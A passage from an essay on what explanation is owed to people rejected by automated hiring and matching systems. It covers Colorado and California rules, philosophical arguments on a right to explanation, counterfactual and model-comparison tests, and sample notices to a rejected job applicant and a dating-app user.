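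The employment law firm Fisher Phillips reads the draft more strictly in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. On that reading, an employer must be able to give the principal reasons why the tool produced an adverse result, and can't use a tool if its vendor can't supply them. This would be a strong incentive to build models that people can explain. The final rules would work better if their examples made clear that reporting a score isn't the same as giving the reason for it.

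Employers may also have trouble arguing that a score made no difference. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, the draft presumes that a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer would then need evidence, such as notes made at the time, that someone had exercised independent judgement. The presumption would apply to a recruiter who saw the 65 and rejected the applicant, even if he had barely glanced at the number.

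An organisation may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so. Unlike the GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the law doesn't require it to submit the secret to a court or regulator first. The draft rules limit this exception for software vendors, which must still give employers enough information to comply with the law, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret. A counterfactual could often meet this requirement.

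Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. Applicants gain no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify them. If a violation can be fixed, a company normally gets 60 days to fix it before facing action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department is unlikely to check many notices against the models behind them.

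The details may still change. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, a revised draft was due by September 23 and comments are open until at least October 26. The attorney general must adopt final rules before the law takes effect in January.

California's rules on automated decisions fall under its consumer privacy law, and their main duties start in January 2027. A person can ask a business how its technology processed her data to produce an output about her, which is closer to the European right than to Colorado's list of principal reasons. But the rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a recruiter's involvement matters more than in Colorado. Colorado's law also covers some data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's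 *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). A company that recruits in both states and in Europe could owe a rejected applicant any of three different explanations, depending on where she lives and how closely a recruiter looked at her file.

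## What is owed when no precise account exists?

When a service rejects an applicant and says it can't explain her score, what it owes her depends on why it can't. In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham list three sources of opacity: a system may be complex, protected by a patent or trade secret, or deliberately obscure. For the applicant, it is more useful to ask what the service could do about the opacity.

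Sometimes nobody can give a short, true account. Suppose an opaque model takes 0.2 points off the applicant's score for each of 100 phrases in her résumé. Together the phrases lower her score by 20 points, but removing any one of them would leave her in fourth place. A sentence naming three of the phrases would explain only 0.6 of the 20 points.

In other cases, the company could give an account but has never built the means to do so. It might have scored her résumé once and never scored an edited copy for comparison. Or it may know what lowered her score and refuse to tell her.

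Edwards and Veale (2018) write in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that meaningful information about a model's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought", and a company that hasn't tried to provide it has an obvious reason to claim that nobody could. Even with the 100 phrases, the company could truthfully tell her that no single phrase lowered her score by more than a fifth of a point, which would keep her from rewriting one line in the hope of a much better score.

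When two companies are involved, a refusal to explain a score can also look like an inability. The employer can't explain the score because the software vendor keeps the model secret, and the vendor won't because the employer made the decision. Together they could tell the applicant what happened, so when the employer buys the software, it should insist that the vendor help explain scores.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that, where opaque systems are a moral problem, a company that could develop a way to make its system's rules understandable must either do so or avoid using the system. A company that refuses to explain has to justify its secrecy. If nobody can give a short account, the harder question is whether the model should make the decision at all.

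### Acting and speaking for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. A maths teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh bases her answer on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. She argues that a right to explanation is justified if it protects this interest better than the alternatives and imposes only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

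One alternative would be to give people evidence without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would have had the same evidence and done nothing with it. Similarly, someone who hears that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are probably a poor sign of it.

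The company should therefore give its rule and its reason. The applicant might read, "We take off points for gaps of more than a year because we think people's skills go out of date." She could then dispute the belief as well as the dates.

This right covers general rules and doesn't require a history of each score, which keeps the cost down. A company could keep a complex model and describe it with simpler rules that are roughly true. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian welfare system that looked for overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases.

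But a general description can omit the rule that decided somebody's case. Grant and colleagues imagine a court's risk model that treats anyone called Aloysius as extremely dangerous. The name is so rare that a good summary of the model would leave the rule out. "We reward relevant skills and job titles" could describe most applicants' scores well and still omit the gap that put this applicant fourth. She needs a test of her own file as well as the general rules.

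Vredenburgh also leaves open how far the right extends in hiring. She considers a single employer's decision less serious than a decision about credit, and notes that American discrimination law requires employers to justify themselves only after evidence of unfairness appears. But she also argues that individual explanations matter less when different decision-makers use different criteria. If 20 employers each have an independent 10% chance of shortlisting an applicant, the chance that at least one does is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all 20 use the same matching model and it marks the applicant down for the same gap each time, that chance could be close to 10%. A service that scores applicants for many employers therefore owes them more explanation than any one of those employers would.

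Most people will also need help to use an explanation. Vredenburgh proposes experts who would help people for free, like the caseworkers who used to tell welfare claimants in Indiana which form they had forgotten to sign. An adviser who saw hundreds of rejections could notice that parents returning to work kept losing points, a pattern no parent could see from their own letter.

### Consideration as well as explanation

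A judge who decides bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she freely admits how she decided. Grant and colleagues use this example to argue that openness isn't enough. They doubt that employers generally have a duty to explain their hiring decisions, but they think decision-makers owe people "due consideration", which means deciding in a way that responds properly to their moral claims.

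One such claim is that a decision-maker shouldn't ignore readily available evidence in someone's favour. In their example, a risk score labels a defendant dangerous because of his past crimes, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused them and that surgeons have removed it. The judge must consider this testimony because the score can't. In hiring, an applicant's cover letter might explain that she spent a gap in her work history on parental leave, while the model reads only résumés. The service could tell her exactly how many points she lost for the gap and still treat her unfairly by ignoring the letter.

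People can also demand that a decision-maker ignore some evidence, even if it helps to predict the outcome. One résumé screener learned to favour applicants called Jared, and Amazon abandoned a hiring model that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Deleting sex from the data isn't enough, because other details can reveal it. Nobody can be confident that a model avoids forbidden rules without knowing which rules it follows.

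Grant and colleagues imagine software that predicts perfectly how each juror would vote and follows the same reasoning as the juror. They think it would still be wrong to replace the jurors with it, because no member of the community would take responsibility for the verdict. Having a person approve whatever the software recommends wouldn't solve this.

It is less clear that every job rejection needs this kind of deliberation. Grant and colleagues discuss juries, soldiers, financial advisers and people who make medical decisions for a partner, where the stakes or the personal trust are unusually high. An employer with 2,000 applications for three jobs can't deliberate at length about each one, but it can have a person with the power to change the result consider the case of any applicant who asks.

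These duties can also conflict. Grant and colleagues accept that qualified people have a claim to an accurate procedure, and an opaque model may be the most accurate one available. They reply that interpretable models often perform about as well, though the evidence is weaker for résumés.

### Why does the model have these rules?

Grant and colleagues cite Selbst and Barocas (2018), who argue that people who call for explanations would learn more from how an organisation developed and used its model than from how the model works. Suppose a company trained its model to predict who would turn up for interviews, because it already had those records. Parents returning to work had often missed interviews for lack of childcare. An exact account of a parent's score would show a 15-point penalty for the career gap, but not that the company could have trained the model on job performance instead.

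This approach is especially useful when nobody can follow the calculation, because the developers can still say what they trained the model to predict, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it. But it wouldn't help an applicant discover that the software had misread a date in her résumé.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale are more doubtful about explanation as a remedy. They fear that the search for a right to explanation in European data protection law may be "at best distracting". They also worry about a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that looks like a remedy but changes nothing. They see more promise in other parts of the law, including rights to erase and transfer data, impact assessments and certification.

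The University of Edinburgh (2019), announcing a seminar based largely on their paper, also asked whether individual remedies suit harms to whole groups. This is a good objection to relying on letters alone, because an examiner with 10,000 files can tell whether the penalty for gaps falls mainly on mothers, but an applicant can't tell that from her own letter. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that it must be possible for governing power to be widely known and challenged. If he is right, the examiner's findings should also be public.

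An applicant needs a way to correct her own case, whatever else the company does for applicants as a group. An impact assessment won't find one applicant's misread date, and erasing her data won't help if she needs the company to consider it.

*No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Even if that is correct, a company that chooses to give a reason must not give a false one. Similarly, a shop may have no duty to describe its products, but it must not lie in the descriptions it prints. The service that blamed the applicant's leadership experience breaks this simpler duty.

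### Should an unexplained model decide?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explanations added to opaque models "fool's gold". They accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, but think it better to face that trade-off openly. Like Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, they would rather replace an opaque model than explain it afterwards.

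Under Vredenburgh's test, the right to explanation doesn't apply when the stakes are low. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something a person is entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to meet its rules. When a decision distributes an important benefit that people compete for, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. A job offer seems to belong in the last group, since no applicant is entitled to a particular job. But being shut out of most jobs by one shared model looks more like a serious harm.

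High stakes alone don't rule out opaque methods. Grant and colleagues cite London (2019), who observes that doctors often can't explain how their diagnostic methods work and argues that using such methods doesn't wrong patients. But doctors can usually follow up with their patients and see whether a diagnosis was right. A matching service works for the employer and rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

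The lack of an explanation is therefore more serious in hiring, because other ways of catching mistakes are missing. A company that wants to keep an opaque model should have to provide them. It could measure how often it rejects good applicants and let a person reconsider any rejection. Unless it does both, it could reasonably use the model to decide which applications a recruiter reads first, but not to reject people automatically.

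### Recruiters invent reasons too

People often can't explain their own decisions accurately, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as follows before rejecting it:

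1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, the concern is mistaken.

The first premise is plausible for some recruiters and some models. The second is much weaker, because even if models do no worse than recruiters, both might fall short of what applicants are owed. Grant and colleagues make a similar reply, accepting that their argument also gives reasons against relying on human judgement in some cases. They add that an interpretable model may be better than either a human or an opaque model.

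A company can also rerun a model on the same résumé without the gap. This test takes seconds, and requiring it isn't unfair just because nobody can perform it on a recruiter. A model repeats its mistake for every applicant it scores, possibly across many employers. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situations.

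Human review isn't automatically a remedy. A recruiter who sees a score of 65 may reject the applicant because of it and sincerely say that she lacked leadership. A useful review needs someone who reads the application before seeing the score, records which facts mattered, and has the authority to change the result. Employers can also test their recruiters by giving them made-up applications that differ in only one respect. If they test models but not recruiters, they are applying a double standard, and the fair response is to examine recruiters more closely rather than relax the scrutiny of models.

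### Trade secrets and gaming

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers four objections to full transparency: publishing the data would invade people's privacy, publishing the model would let people game it, competitors would benefit, and the public might learn little because sophisticated models are hard to understand.

These are good objections to publishing everything, but much weaker objections to telling an applicant which of her own details mattered. A competitor can't rebuild a model with 600 million parameters by learning that a gap lowered one score. A very simple formula is easier to work out, and a few applicants could recover the one in the toy case by comparing letters. But if a company's main asset is a five-term formula that determines people's prospects, protecting it doesn't seem important enough to justify withholding explanations from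 applicants.

Secrecy also limits gaming to people with contacts or money rather than preventing it. Someone who has a friend at the matching service, or who can afford a coach, may learn to hide a gap, while other applicants don't know that gaps matter. Vredenburgh makes the related point that dominant groups in unjust societies keep their positions partly by hoarding knowledge.

She also suggests telling people what generally causes success instead of which proxies earn points. If a ranking of universities counts gyms as a sign of student welfare, universities will build gyms. Advice about what improves students' welfare gives universities a better target. Such advice helps job seekers with their next application, but it doesn't explain their last rejection. "Keep your programming skills current" is good general advice, but an applicant whose skills were current throughout the gap wouldn't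 learn about the penalty from it.

### Is a comforting false reason harmless?

A service might defend the sentence about leadership as a kindness because the applicant can't change the gap in her past, the truth might upset her, and almost everyone could use more leadership experience.

Vredenburgh answers that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who try to act on them. These people may change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals, or fail to hold anyone to account. The applicant could spend six months leading a volunteer project, apply again and get the same score of 65. The sentence also protects the company from the complaint she is most entitled to make, which is about the gap.

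The harm adds up even if most readers ignore the message. If a service sends it to 10,000 people and one in 50 spends 40 hours acting on it, those 200 people waste 8,000 hours in total. The company also misses complaints that might have revealed a fault in its model.

A company can be kind without lying when the truth is cruel. It can word the truth gently or give no reason. "We can't tell you why you scored lower" is disappointing, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

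### What a service can say truthfully

Much of what an applicant needs to know doesn't depend on a full account of the model. For example, the service can list the documents it scored. It has to be more careful when describing what it didn't use. Even if it didn't give the model the applicant's sex, it may be wrong to say that sex played no part in the score, because the model can infer it from other details.

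The service can also report which changes it tested and how each one affected her score. Listing the changes that made no difference can save her wasted effort. If none of 30 changes would have put her on the shortlist on its own, that is worth telling her too, as long as she understands that a combination might have.

The service can separately check how firmly the score supports the result. If it uses a language model, it can score the same file repeatedly. If the applicant makes the shortlist in 12 of 20 runs, her result depended largely on chance, though twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often she would make it (the 95% interval is about 36% to 81%). Getting the same score every time doesn't show that the scoring is justified. The toy formula gives her 65 on every run, and would do so however arbitrary the penalty was.

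A more demanding test compares different models that are equally accurate overall. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of people that two models get wrong, and e₁₂ the share that both get wrong. If the models only answer yes or no, they disagree about

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Suppose two models are each wrong about 20% of people. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If both are wrong about the same 15% of people, they disagree on 10%, and if they share no mistakes, they disagree on 40%. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a particular person's result depended on which model the company chose.

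The company could train 20 versions of the model on the same data with different random starts, keep those with similar accuracy, and count how many shortlist the applicant. If it keeps all 20 and 6 shortlist her, the company could have chosen a version that shortlisted her without losing accuracy. This doesn't mean that she has a 30% chance of being suitable. All 20 could also share a fault from the training data, so even if none shortlisted her, that wouldn't prove the rejection was right.

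Grant and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a court ignores an accurate risk tool and uses random scores, so it detains one harmless man and releases another. The first man can object that he isn't dangerous and that the court had no basis for treating him worse than the second. Scores from equally accurate models aren't random, because they reflect real information about applicants in general. But if the models keep reversing the order of the third and fourth applicants, the service has little basis for telling the fourth that the third was a better match. It could average the models' scores or ask a recruiter to compare the two applicants.

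The same comparison can test a rule. If the gap lowers the score by 15 points in the company's version and by almost nothing in another that is just as accurate, the company can drop the penalty without making worse predictions. An applicant who knew this would have a strong argument for changing the rule.

Error rates are harder to obtain, because the service rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done. To find out, it has to send some randomly chosen low scorers to interviewers. If interviewers like 10 of 50 such people, they would probably like between 10% and 34% of all rejected applicants with similarly low scores (a 95% interval).

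Limiting the figure to people with a similar gap makes it more relevant to the applicant but less certain, because there are fewer of them. With 4 successes out of 10, the interval runs from 12% to 74%.

Finally, the service can say who made the decision, how to correct the data, and how to ask a person to reconsider. An explanation alone doesn't change the result, so people also need a way to appeal. Vredenburgh notes that an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should make one.

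### A notice for the rejected applicant

Suppose the service replaces its formula with an opaque model, and the applicant again scores 65 and comes fourth. The service has run the tests described above but can't account for the whole score. It could write to her as follows. The figures are invented, and nobody has tested the wording on real applicants.

> You are not on the shortlist for this job. We used software to draw up the shortlist, and nobody has read your application yet. The software compared your résumé with the job description. We trained it on records of which past applicants passed our interviews. Your score of 65 put you fourth, and we shortlisted three people. We did not give the software your name, age or sex, but your résumé may contain clues to them. We can't tell you everything that affected your score, but we changed parts of your résumé and scored it again. Without the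 gap from January 2023 to February 2024, you would have scored 79 and come second. Adding a year of leadership experience made no difference. The result was close. We tried 20 other versions of the software that are about as accurate, and 6 of them put you on the shortlist. The software also makes mistakes. We sent interviewers 50 applications it had rejected from people with similar gaps, and they wanted to meet 10 of those people. If these dates are wrong, or you want to tell us about the gap, you can reply by 14 May. You can also ask for a review without giving a reason. A recruiter who can change the shortlist will read your whole application without seeing the score. We won't fill the places before then.

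The notice doesn't give a reason for the penalty, because the company doesn't know why its model learned it. A company that did know should give the reason. If no single change would have put her on the shortlist, the company should report that in the third paragraph instead.

### A notice for a dating suggestion

Now suppose a dating service suggests Ben to Ana. Both have agreed to share that they like hiking and want children. The service could write:

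> Our software predicts that you and Ben are more likely than most pairs to like each other. It used both your profiles, how far apart you live, and your activity on the app. We don't know which of these mattered most. You both like hiking and want children, which may give you something to talk about, but we haven't checked whether either affected this suggestion. About 8 in 100 suggestions like this lead to a match. You can ignore this one and keep looking. In Settings, you can correct your profile or stop us from using your activity.

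This notice doesn't include tests of Ana's file or a comparison of models. Ana loses little if the suggestion is poor, and she can look at other profiles or use another app. The rejected applicant can't ignore her score, because the company has already used it to deny her a chance at the job. A detailed account would also reveal more about Ben, whose choices affect the score as much as Ana's do.

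The amount of computation matters too. Testing with 30 edited files and 20 extra versions of the model requires 50 more scores per person, or 50,000 for 1,000 rejected applicants. A dating service that sent 20 million suggestions a day would need a billion more scores a day, so it could reasonably test a sample and publish the results.

Which notice people should get depends on what the score does, so some dating members should get the longer one. If the software hid Ana from every other member, she would have no suggestion to ignore and no way to know what had happened. The service should then tell her that it hid her, test what would have changed the result, and let a person review it. Similarly, a job site that only suggests a vacancy can send a notice like Ana's, while a mentoring programme that uses scores to award ten funded places owes the people it turns down one like the applicant's.
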